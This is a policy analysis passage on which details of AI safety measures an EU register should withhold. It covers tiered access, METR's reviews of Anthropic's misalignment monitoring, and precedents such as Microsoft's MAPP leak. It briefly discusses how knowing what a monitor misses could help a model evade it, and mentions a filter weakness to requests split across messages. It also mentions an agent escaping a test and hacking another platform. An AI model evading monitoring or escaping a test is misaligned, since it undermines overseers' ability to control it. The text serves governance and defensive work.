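Under GRADE, the overall rating is the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. If the Office cared only about weapons, the whole measure would therefore rate as very low. Refusing to recognise it for that reason would be a mistake, because a provider that is about to publish a model's weights can't add the safeguard afterwards, and the possible harm is extreme. As with the brain bleed, there is a reasonable case for a firm recommendation despite weak evidence, at least if the unfiltered model would contain enough knowledge to be dangerous. For a model that stays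 on the provider's own servers, "consider" would be enough, since the provider can also filter its answers and watch for misuse.

The entry would then need a scope. The Office could recognise filtering for reducing knowledge relevant to biological weapons in a text model that a provider trains from scratch and whose weights it plans to publish. It would exclude three other uses:

- filtering as the only protection for a model that can search the web or read documents from its users, because they could supply the missing knowledge;
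- filtering against toxic language or other behaviours, where the evidence is weaker;
- filtering as a reason to skip tests before release.

A provider could cite this entry to show that it had chosen a suitable method, but not to prove that the model was safe to publish. It would still have to show that its own filter had caught most of the relevant text.

Two studies would do most to improve the grades. In the first, an independent team would repeat the experiment on a model close to the frontier and let well-funded attackers try to restore the knowledge. In the second, an uplift study, half of the novices would use the filtered model and half the unfiltered one. If the two groups did equally well, the Office should withdraw the firm recommendation, even if the filtered model still scored much lower on the knowledge test.

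## Which details of a safety measure should be kept from the public

An experiment in which well-funded attackers try to restore filtered knowledge would show the AI Office how much protection the filter gives, but a full write-up would show other attackers where to start. Eder and colleagues would handle this through tiered access, giving different groups of readers different amounts of detail about the same entry. The Office would still have to decide which details belong in which tier.

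### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. The key is a short piece of information that the users can change. Hundreds of soldiers may have to learn how a cipher works, so the enemy will probably find out too. An army can replace a stolen key in a day, but replacing the whole cipher could take months.

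Modern cryptographers publish their designs on purpose. Anyone can read the specification of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, and specialists have spent more than twenty years looking for a practical way to break it without finding one. That record is better evidence of security than a company's assurance that its secret design is safe.

Under this principle, a register would publish how a measure works and withhold the parts that a provider can easily change. In a test for dangerous knowledge, those parts are the questions. The register could publish the subjects, the scoring rules and a few harmless sample questions, and keep the rest secret so that nobody trains a model on them. But specialists need weeks to write a new set, so a leak would be much harder to fix than the loss of a cryptographic key.

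A content filter fits the principle less well because it has no key. It has learned from examples which requests to block, and a retrained version may share many of the old one's weaknesses. Someone who knows the old filter well may therefore still be able to exploit some of those weaknesses after an update.

Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to explain in 2004 why computer scientists and soldiers have opposite instincts about secrecy. Computer scientists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire argued that either can be right, because disclosure has two separate effects: it helps attackers and it helps defenders. The table gives his four combinations, with examples from AI safety added:

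| | Defenders learn little | Defenders learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers learn little** | Secrecy isn't worth the trouble (an entry's review date) | Publish (the design of a good cipher) |
| **Attackers learn a lot** | Keep it secret (the position of one company's alarms) | Tell the defenders who can act on it (a new jailbreak that works on several models) |

Swire also asked how long a hidden defence stays hidden. That depends on how many attacks it faces, how much attackers learn from each one, how easily they tell each other, and how often the defenders change it. Most of these factors work against a filter on a popular chatbot. Attackers can try thousands of requests at almost no cost and post the successful ones online, so they will learn much of what the provider hides. A thief who breaks into a data centre to steal a model's weights may get only one attempt, so an alarm the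 thief doesn't expect is very useful.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether such reasoning carries over to AI research. They consider whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether each could use it. They also consider whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how hard it would be to spread. They conclude that AI researchers can't simply adopt the norms of software security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders. A software company can usually send its customers a patch, but no patch will make people more suspicious of phone calls after somebody publishes a better way to imitate a voice.

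A simple calculation shows why the speed of the fix matters. Suppose a tester finds a weakness that attackers would otherwise discover in ten months, and that attackers use it as soon as they know about it. If nobody warns the defenders, they start work when the attacks begin. The table shows how long attackers can use the weakness:

| | The fix takes 6 months | The fix takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
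| Publish everything now | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tell only the defenders now | 0 months | 14 months |
| Tell nobody | 6 months, from month 10 | 24 months, from month 10 |

Telling only the defenders works best in both columns, but this assumes that the tester can reach all of them, that none of them leaks the information and that they hurry without public pressure. Publication reaches defenders whom the tester doesn't know, and it does limited damage if the fix is quick but much more if the fix is slow. The benefit of secrecy also depends on the ten months. If attackers would find the weakness next week anyway, secrecy gains the defenders only a week.

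The AI Office has the best case for withholding a detail when attackers would learn a lot from it, the people who can't see it could do little to improve defences, and nobody can fix the weakness quickly. Most details in an entry don't meet these conditions, because entries mainly describe defences rather than their weaknesses.

Measures against loss of control raise an extra problem, because the attacker may be a model. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a detailed public account of how a company catches sabotage could end up in a later model's training data. Nobody knows how much a model would gain from this, but the possibility is a reason to publish the general design of such monitoring and withhold the exact triggers.

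### What EU rules already keep confidential

The AI Office already receives a lot of information that the public never sees. Measure 1.4 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to give the Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks, and to every update, within five business days of confirming them.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports if and so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make a safety or security measure less effective. The summary of a Model Report must still describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

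This test considers only one of Swire's two effects, because a company may remove a detail that would help attackers without asking whether it would help defenders more. The company also makes the first decision itself, and readers may be unable to tell whether it removed a passage to stop attackers or to keep information from competitors. In a later paper, Swire treated security and competition as separate motives for secrecy, and a register should record them separately. A security reason usually expires once somebody fixes the weakness, but a commercial one can last as long as the method is profitable.

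Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, including its AI Office, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. This protects, among other things, trade secrets, source code, public security and the effectiveness of inspections. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against cyberattack, and must delete it when they no longer need it for the original purpose.

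The duty to delete fits badly with a permanent register. If the Office asks a provider for a test report to check compliance, it can't assume it may keep the report for years as evidence for an entry. Collecting evidence for the register separately, through the secure channels that Eder and colleagues recommend, would be safer.

Article 78 also has no ready-made middle tier. It allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement, but it has no similar provision for a rival provider or a university laboratory that wants to check a test. The Office could solve most of this with a submission form on which the company agrees who may read each field. A company that refused to let any outsider see its evidence could still submit it, but the Office should then be slower to recognise the measure.

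### Dividing the entry on model weights

The earlier example entry, on encrypting model weights, has ten fields. Neither the Code nor the Act sets a division, so the one below is an illustration. Vetted readers would be providers of models with systemic risk, evaluators approved by the AI Office, and researchers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Only the officials and Scientific Panel members working on the entry could read the last tier.

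| Field | Public | Vetted readers | AI Office only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Everything | – | – | The Code already discusses theft of weights |
| Objective | Everything | – | – | Readers need it to judge the method; attackers learn nothing |
| Method | General design and strength of encryption | Advice on setting it up, with common mistakes | Each provider's own arrangement | A sound design survives publication; a plan of one company's system mainly helps a thief |
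| Conditions of use | Everything | – | – | Companies must be able to find out what the Office expects |
| Evidence | Who tested the measure, with what budget and time, and whether they obtained the weights | Full test method and results, without the company's name | Reports that identify a company and its unfixed weaknesses | Outsiders need enough to judge the test; thieves could use the rest |
| Cost | A range | Costs by size of system | Each provider's figures | Prices and contracts are commercial secrets |
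| Known limits | Kinds of attack that the measure doesn't stop | Weaknesses that other providers can check for and fix | Weaknesses without a fix, at a named company | Defenders need a warning that they can act on |
| Status | Everything | – | – | A secret status would defeat the purpose of a register |
| Review date | The date, and a notice of any early review | The reason, once vetted readers can act on it | The reason, until then | A notice warns users without describing the weakness |
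| Submitter and conflicts of interest | Everything | – | – | Readers need to know who gains from recognition |

Half of the fields are completely public, and the other half are partly public. This is reasonable for a measure based on encryption, where the design was never meant to be secret. An entry on a content filter or monitoring for sabotage would have to leave out more of the method.

The evidence field is the hardest to divide between public and vetted readers, because the proposal's verifiability criterion conflicts with its allowance for partial disclosure. A public reader would learn that a hired team with €1 million and several months had failed to get the weights, but not what the team tried. If the team had spent most of its time on one unpromising approach, only the vetted readers could notice.

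The vetted tier therefore needs some readers who don't sell models, because other providers may prefer an easy test to a hard one. It also shouldn't become very large, because restricted schemes leak, and a weakness that hundreds of people know about is unlikely to stay secret for two years.

### What readers lose when a company withholds evidence

Someone who sees only the public tier has to trust whoever saw the rest. The evaluator METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports give some idea of the problems this can cause.

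Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form. The report covers misalignment, the danger that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions, and argues that catastrophic harm from it was unlikely as of July 2026. An appendix describes how the company monitors the models its own staff use.

In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public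 evidence suggested.

If they are right, an official who relied on public documents would have graded this monitoring too highly, and other companies might then have copied it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since knowing what a monitoring system misses could help somebody avoid it. But without them, a company with a similar system can't check whether it has the same weakness. By the reasoning behind Swire's table, such examples belong in the vetted tier.

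Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. The company removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. But if a company uses such a veto, the public may never learn that a critical review existed. An AI Office that relied on outside reviewers would need a contract under which the company could ask for redactions but couldn't block publication of the verdict.

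METR had better terms in November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR could also state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers.

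That explanation combines a commercial reason with a safety reason. If AI progress is already dangerously fast, helping competitors speed up could increase the risk to everyone. But a company that cared only about its market position would make the same redactions.

Some of what a company withholds would be of little use to a rival. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report describe this acceleration. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

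The public wording was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out how close the call was. METR was less reassuring in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concluding that the risk of catastrophe was low but that the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A register should therefore always disclose how uncertain a grade is, even when it withholds the data behind the grade.

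Access to non-public material can also reveal plain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) used such material to review an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also judged that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. It still agreed with the report's conclusion, but partly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A register that recorded only the conclusion would have omitted the problem with the survey, and another company might have used the same questions.

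Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. She points out that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that a company's training may have taught its models to do well on the tests. An investor can accept an auditor's signature on a company's accounts because accountants largely agree on how to check them. Safety researchers don't yet agree to that extent on how to check a model, so readers learn much less from a signature. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence from October had several plausible interpretations, and Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers often disagree about the same proposal. Two or three people with access to secret evidence could easily reach a conclusion that another group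 wouldn't share.

The AI Office can't publish everything, but it could copy a practice from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Each register entry could similarly state whether the grade depends on withheld evidence. If it does, the Office should ask at least two groups of vetted readers to assess that evidence separately, and should publish how far they agreed.

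### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A current case shows how hard it is to decide how long to keep a secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

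The companies reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

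The three conditions for secrecy mostly support this decision. Attackers would learn a lot from the methods, but most defenders would learn little they could use, because a bank can replace its encryption without understanding the weakness. The fix is also slow. The two companies had expected to need several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer.

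Cryptographers outside the two companies lose the most from this secrecy because they can't check whether the weaknesses extend to other systems or whether the public has time to prepare. US authorities have also concluded that there is no immediate and widespread threat, but they too are asking the public to trust an assessment of secret evidence.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in wider use of cryptography.

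Her doubt is well founded. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, although they haven't revealed whether they found the same ones. A third may soon find one too, and it might tell nobody. In the earlier calculation, the ten months before attackers make the discovery themselves could shrink to three or four. Secrecy would then give defenders much less time than the migration takes.

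But Goldwasser calls responsible disclosure essential, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and prepare for it, and she doesn't want the companies to publish the methods now. She objects to slowing the research itself, and the companies cite her to support continuing theirs. Both sides accept a period of secrecy but could still disagree about its length. Her argument supports a short one, with an early date for showing the details to more cryptographers.

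Anthropic had published other AI-assisted findings only days earlier, on 30 November. They concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. According to Goldwasser, the new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems now in use. Attackers therefore gain almost nothing from reading about the attack, while designers can use it to choose safer settings. Anthropic published the finding that mainly helps defenders and withheld the one that could help attackers, which fits Swire's table well.

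The case also shows a flaw in the example entry on model weights. That entry calls for an immediate review if somebody publishes a serious attack on the cipher or the hardware, but here the discoverers have decided not to publish. The advice to adopt post-quantum methods suggests that the problem is in how computers agree on keys, so it may matter more for weights in transit than in storage. Providers would need to know that quickly. It would be better to start a review after any credible report of a serious attack, public or confidential, and to announce publicly that the entry is under early review.

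The AI Office can only post that notice if somebody tells it about the attack. In their statement, the two companies mention reporting the weaknesses to the US government but don't mention any European authority.

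## How tiered access has worked in other fields

The example entry on model weights only works if its vetted readers keep what they learn to themselves. Security companies, pollution regulators, chemical plants and biologists already share sensitive information under restrictions, though information has leaked from at least one of their schemes.

### Labels for security warnings

Security teams often want to warn each other about an attack without tipping off the attackers. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) gives them labels that show how widely a warning may be shared. According to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, a British government body created the protocol in 1999. An international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), has led work on it since 2015 and published the current version in August 2022.

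| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who were told |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, whoever supplies the information chooses its label and can add further restrictions. Recipients need that person's permission to share the information more widely than the label allows, but they can still act on it. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that a recipient may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect an outside organisation as long as it doesn't share the information with that organisation. An AI company could likewise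 block a new jailbreak for all its customers without describing it to them.

The protocol has no procedure for vetting recipients and no penalty for ignoring a label, so each group that uses it adds its own. Colleges and research institutions exchange security information through REN-ISAC, which admits representatives only after they have been nominated and vetted (REN-ISAC, 2023). Members must report a suspected breach to a committee immediately, and the consequences range from counselling to loss of membership. The *Code of Conduct* of Health-ISAC, the equivalent group for healthcare, allows immediate suspension.

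Information can also spread too far without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a company passes an AMBER warning to a client, and the client passes it to its security contractor under the same label. The contractor could then share it with other clients, who could pass it to their own contractors. CISA points out that AMBER would soon mean the same as GREEN, and that a contractor may be in another country or belong to a foreign government. It therefore tells several kinds of recipient to change the label to AMBER+STRICT before they pass a warning on.

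A missing label can also cause confusion, because organisations have different defaults. CISA's guide tells people to treat unlabelled information in a conversation as CLEAR, whereas REN-ISAC treats it as AMBER. Someone used to CISA's rule could publish a remark that a REN-ISAC member thought was confidential.

Traffic Light Protocol labels aren't legally binding. According to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), US agencies follow them on information that people share voluntarily, unless a law or policy conflicts. The labels don't affect freedom-of-information laws. Similarly, if somebody requested a restricted field under the EU's law on access to documents, the AI Office would have to show that one of that law's exceptions applied, such as the one for public security.

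Organisations around the world use the protocol, which suggests that people find the labels easy to apply. Nobody appears to have measured how often recipients ignore them.

A register could easily copy the labels, but the company supplying the information should not choose them. A company that had found a weakness in a widely used filter might mark it RED to avoid embarrassment, and other companies with the same filter would never hear about it. It would be better for the AI Office to choose the label after hearing the company's reasons.

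### Microsoft's early warnings

When Microsoft releases a security update, attackers compare the new software with the old to find out which flaw it fixes. They can then attack customers who haven't installed the update. Van Horenbeeck (2012), in *Inside the MAPP program*, explained that makers of antivirus and similar products used to race these attackers. Microsoft set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give the defenders a head start.

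Shortly before an update, Microsoft sends its partners a technical description of each flaw and instructions for recognising an attack that uses it. Some partners also get proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw harmlessly, to test their products. Partners are not allowed to release their protection before the update comes out.

Microsoft requires partners to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to sell products or services that protect its customers. Partners may not make or sell tools for attacking networks, and they must disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. After each monthly update, they send Microsoft one report on the quality of the information and another on the protections they built with it. Microsoft alone decides who may join or stay, and it publishes the partners' names.

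In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from its Active Protections Program (MAPP) for breaching the program's agreement, according to Microsoft's *MAPP Update*. *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg story published by Claims Journal, reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign.

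### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The latest suspected leak concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a serious flaw in it at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 8 July. According to Babu's *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert*, Microsoft notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July. The fix was incomplete, and attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons.

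Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro told Reuters that somebody in the programme had most likely used the information to build the attack. The timing supports his view, as does the fact that at least three Chinese groups attacked at the same time, which experts quoted in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) considered highly unusual.

The three dates, which fall fourteen days, five days and one day before the planned fix, may also narrow down where a leak came from. The Wire China reports that most partners got 24 hours' notice and a small group up to two weeks, and Microsoft now has a tier with five days' notice. If each date was for a different tier, most partners heard about the flaw only on the day the attacks began. A leak from a partner with earlier notice would have given the attackers much more time to prepare.

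None of this proves there was a leak. Some people outside the programme had known about the flaw since May, and the attackers might have found it themselves. A Microsoft spokesperson spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause", and the company does not appear to have published any findings. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, treats Microsoft's later restrictions as apparent confirmation of a leak. But a company might well restrict access because a leak was possible, without knowing that one had happened.

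A leak was possible because Microsoft's Chinese partners had conflicting obligations. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of finding them. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies among about 100 partners. Twelve of them were official supporters of a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, and ten of those twelve had to supply it with at least 20 flaws a year. A company in that position could have trouble keeping its promises to both Microsoft and the Chinese government, though this doesn't show that any of them leaked Microsoft's information.

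Microsoft now sorts partners partly by the laws that apply to them:

| Tier | Notice before the update | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | New partners; the only tier for companies with a legal duty to report flaws, which receive a general description and no proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners without such a duty that also share data on threats |
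| Validate | Not published | Invited partners without such a duty that test Microsoft's guidance |

In August 2025 Microsoft told Bloomberg that the affected companies would get their descriptions only when the update came out, so it may have relaxed the rule since. A six-hour limit is still sensible, because if a Chinese company reports a flaw 48 hours after hearing of it, the update will already have been public for almost two days. The limit gives less protection if an official phones the company and asks for the information at once.

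Microsoft could have expelled all its Chinese partners, but those partners' customers use Microsoft software too. Microsoft still names Alibaba and Baidu on its partner page. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese partners also gives the United States a better view of China's abilities, although he criticised the lack of oversight.

According to Van Horenbeeck, security companies used to release protection hours or days after an update, but with Microsoft's programme it was usually ready at the same time. He concluded that the benefits far outweighed the risks. But he managed the programme for Microsoft and wrote thirteen years before the SharePoint attacks. There seems to be no independent estimate of how the attacks it has stopped compare with the damage from leaks. A critic at Security Conversations calls the programme very secretive and wants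 Microsoft to suspend the two highest tiers.

The AI Office could use Microsoft's distinction between a description and working code. For example, it could warn providers that a content filter misses requests split across several messages, but leave out any prompt that works. Most providers could test their own filters using that description, and a leak would do less harm.

### Trade secrets in pollution control

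The European Commission publishes reference documents on the best available techniques for limiting industrial pollution. To write them, it needs detailed data from individual plants, and some of those data are trade secrets. A competitor that knew how much energy and raw material a plant used could estimate the plant's costs.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised the Industrial Emissions Directive, introduced a rule for sharing such data. Article 13 now divides the participants as follows:

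| Reader | What they may see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Confidential data, with the plant's name | None |
| Officials of member states and EU agencies | Confidential data, with the plant's name | A signed confidentiality and non-disclosure agreement |
| Other participants, including individual companies | Anonymous data | None |
| Representatives of environmental or health groups and of industry associations | Data with the plant's name, in exceptional cases | A signed agreement, and only if anonymous data would make an effective exchange impossible |

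Participants may share only the information technically necessary to write or update the documents, and may not use it for anything else. The finished documents are public. EU-BRITE, the Commission bureau that prepares them, says in its *FAQs* that they describe techniques in general terms and leave out brand names.

Industry associations are in an awkward position. Under a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, participants should not share confidential data with representatives of companies or trade associations that have an economic interest in the industry. An association of steelmakers, for example, has such an interest. The most sensible reading is that its representative may see the data in exceptional cases but may not pass them on to the member companies. This may be difficult for the representative, because those companies pay for the association.

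Article 13 sets no penalty for a leak. A company whose information leaked would have to rely on the signed agreement and on national laws against the misuse of trade secrets. It is also too early to judge the results, because the directive gave the Commission until 1 July 2026 to revise its more detailed rules for the exchange.

This precedent is still useful because it shows that EU law can include the middle tier of access that Article 78 of the AI Act lacks. Legislators specified who may read confidential data, for what purpose, and what they must sign first. The AI Office could copy those terms into its submission form.

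Anonymity would protect AI companies less well than it protects factories. Europe has many plants in most industries, but perhaps only 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk. If a register entry mentioned a provider whose agent had escaped from a test and hacked another company's platform, readers would know it meant OpenAI. The Office would therefore need signed agreements far more often than the Commission does for factories.

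### Reading rooms for chemical accident data

In the United States, a plant that stores large amounts of dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. Part of the plan estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. This information is useful to people who live near the plant, but it could also help an attacker choose a target.

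The EPA had planned to publish these estimates online. The FBI and other agencies objected, and in August 1999 Congress exempted them from ordinary freedom-of-information requests. A year later, the EPA and the Justice Department issued rules that provided for at least 50 reading rooms around the country.

Almost anyone can use a reading room without having to prove that they have a good reason. Visitors show an official photo ID, sign in and read the estimates on paper. They may take notes but not copies. They can look up ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as plants that could affect the area where they live or work.

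The scheme protects the data mainly by making them slow to collect. About 15,000 plants filed plans in the first round. A person limited to ten a month would need 125 years to read them all. A group of 100 people could finish in 15 months, but each would have had to show identification. The limit does little to stop an attacker who already has one plant in mind.

Officials, and researchers with special access, can be fined up to a total of $1 million a year for deliberately releasing the restricted documents. Ordinary visitors are let in partly so that they can tell their neighbours what they have read.

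It is hard to say how well this has worked, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen because attackers had no list of targets, and there is little evidence on how many people use the rooms. The inconvenience is easier to see, since a resident may have to travel a long way during office hours to learn something they could have found on a website in a minute.

A reading room at the AI Office could suit a long test report. An outside researcher could check how a hired team had tried to steal a model's weights, and would leave with a few pages of notes instead of a file that anyone could forward. The room would not keep a jailbreak secret, because a visitor could memorise a short prompt or copy it into a notebook.

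### Biosecurity data held by IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has ordered part of something dangerous. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, published research in *Science* on how AI-designed proteins could get past this software. They withheld the most sensitive data and code from the article and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

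IBBIS keeps the material in several tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants must identify themselves and their institution and explain how they want to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign a legally binding agreement with non-disclosure terms.

IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft provided money for storage and for handling requests.

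If a researcher broke the agreement, IBBIS could refuse further requests and perhaps go to court, but it couldn't get back a file already on the internet. Little is public about how many people have applied or how often the committee has refused, so it's hard to judge how strict the vetting is.

Unlike IBBIS, the AI Office regulates the organisations that give it data and can fine them, so a provider may hesitate to send it a frank account of a failed safeguard. An independent body could hold such evidence and let the Office's assessors read it under agreed conditions. The Office would still need the power to demand the same facts in an investigation. Otherwise, a company could keep them from investigators by voluntarily giving them to the independent body.

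### The closed part of the AI Act database

Most entries in the EU's future database of high-risk AI systems will be public. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 131*, however, providers and public authorities must register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that the public can't see. Only the Commission can read the whole section. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can read the part for their own country. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go only into national registers.

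This arrangement has only two tiers. A researcher who wants to study software that assesses asylum applications can't apply for access to the closed section, even under a non-disclosure agreement.

There is no experience with it yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. Until then the section will probably contain few entries, if any.

### Size, exclusion, loyalty and outside scrutiny

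The schemes differ most in the features that would matter for a group of vetted readers at the AI Office:

| Scheme | Size of the group | Power to exclude members | Conflicts of national loyalty | Scrutiny by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol | From one meeting to a whole profession | Only through the groups that use it | Possible, as information passes from one organisation to the next | Public rules, no figures on leaks |
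| Microsoft's programme | About 100 companies | Strong; Microsoft decides alone | Serious; access now depends on reporting laws | Public list of partners, unpublished investigations |
| EU pollution control | Officials and a limited number of representatives | None stated in Article 13 | Minor; the main conflicts are commercial | Anyone can read the final documents |
| Chemical reading rooms | Anyone with identification | Very little | Hardly considered | Anyone can inspect the data, slowly |
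| IBBIS | Approved applicants | Can refuse an applicant | Possible, since researchers work in many countries | Little published about decisions |
| AI Act database, closed part | The Commission and national authorities | Membership fixed by law | Limited, as each country sees only its own part | None |

A small group is safer because each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 percent with 20 readers and 63 percent with 100, as in Microsoft's programme. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of readers at any plausible rate. The Office could keep each group small by giving people access to particular entries instead of the whole register, since a specialist in biological risk,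 for example, does not need to read about weaknesses in encryption.

Expulsion worked for Microsoft in 2012 because its partners had no right to the information. The AI Office would be in a harder position. If it expelled a provider for leaking, the provider would still have to meet the state of the art, but without the advice on common mistakes that its competitors could read. Its models might become less safe. The Office should therefore publish everything a company needs in order to know what the law requires, so that an expelled company loses only the extra help. It could also write a financial penalty into the access agreement.

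Microsoft's approach to national loyalty is worth copying because it takes into account a company's legal duties as well as where it comes from. But a rule against readers with any duty to report would shut out most of the American companies, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The AI Office should instead ask all readers, including European ones, whether they could be legally required to hand over what another company had disclosed in confidence. Those who answer yes should get a general description once a fix is ready.

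The SharePoint case also shows why outsiders need to see how a restricted scheme is run. More than a year later, the public still doesn't know whether a partner leaked, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the new limits address the cause. The AI Office could make leaks easier to trace by logging who opens each document and slightly varying the wording of each reader's copy. It could also publish the number of readers, rejected applicants and suspected breaches each year, and say what it did about each suspected breach.

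## Can a register stay complete and up to date?

Rules about who may read an entry achieve little if the entry is two years out of date. Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to maintain the register as well as set it up. Public bodies that keep similar lists have often found maintaining them harder than setting them up. Two American lists of software flaws, a library of medical guidelines and a database of pollution controls have all fallen behind, closed or come close to closing.

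### How a software flaw enters the national database

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives security flaws in software common names, so that people can refer to them consistently. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is a flaw in Windows that the WannaCry ransomware used to spread around the world in 2017. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the programme for the US cybersecurity agency CISA and relies on a network of organisations to hand out the identifiers, as CERT-EU's *CVE* explains.

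A name and a short description don't tell a hospital whether its own computers have the flaw or how urgently to fix it. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which belongs to the US standards institute NIST, copies each new CVE record within about an hour. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), its analysts then "enrich" the record with four things:

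- a score for how severe the flaw is;
- the type of mistake that caused it;
- the affected products and versions, in a format that security software can read;
- links to other public information.

The scores and product lists take about 80 percent of the analysts' time. A register of AI safety measures would have a similar imbalance, because anyone can record a test's name in a minute, but documenting its evidence, known limits and status takes expert work.

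### The backlog since February 2024

Until early 2024 the analysts generally kept up. They worked for a contractor, and in February 2024 the contract lapsed.

| Date | What happened | Records waiting |
|---|---|---|
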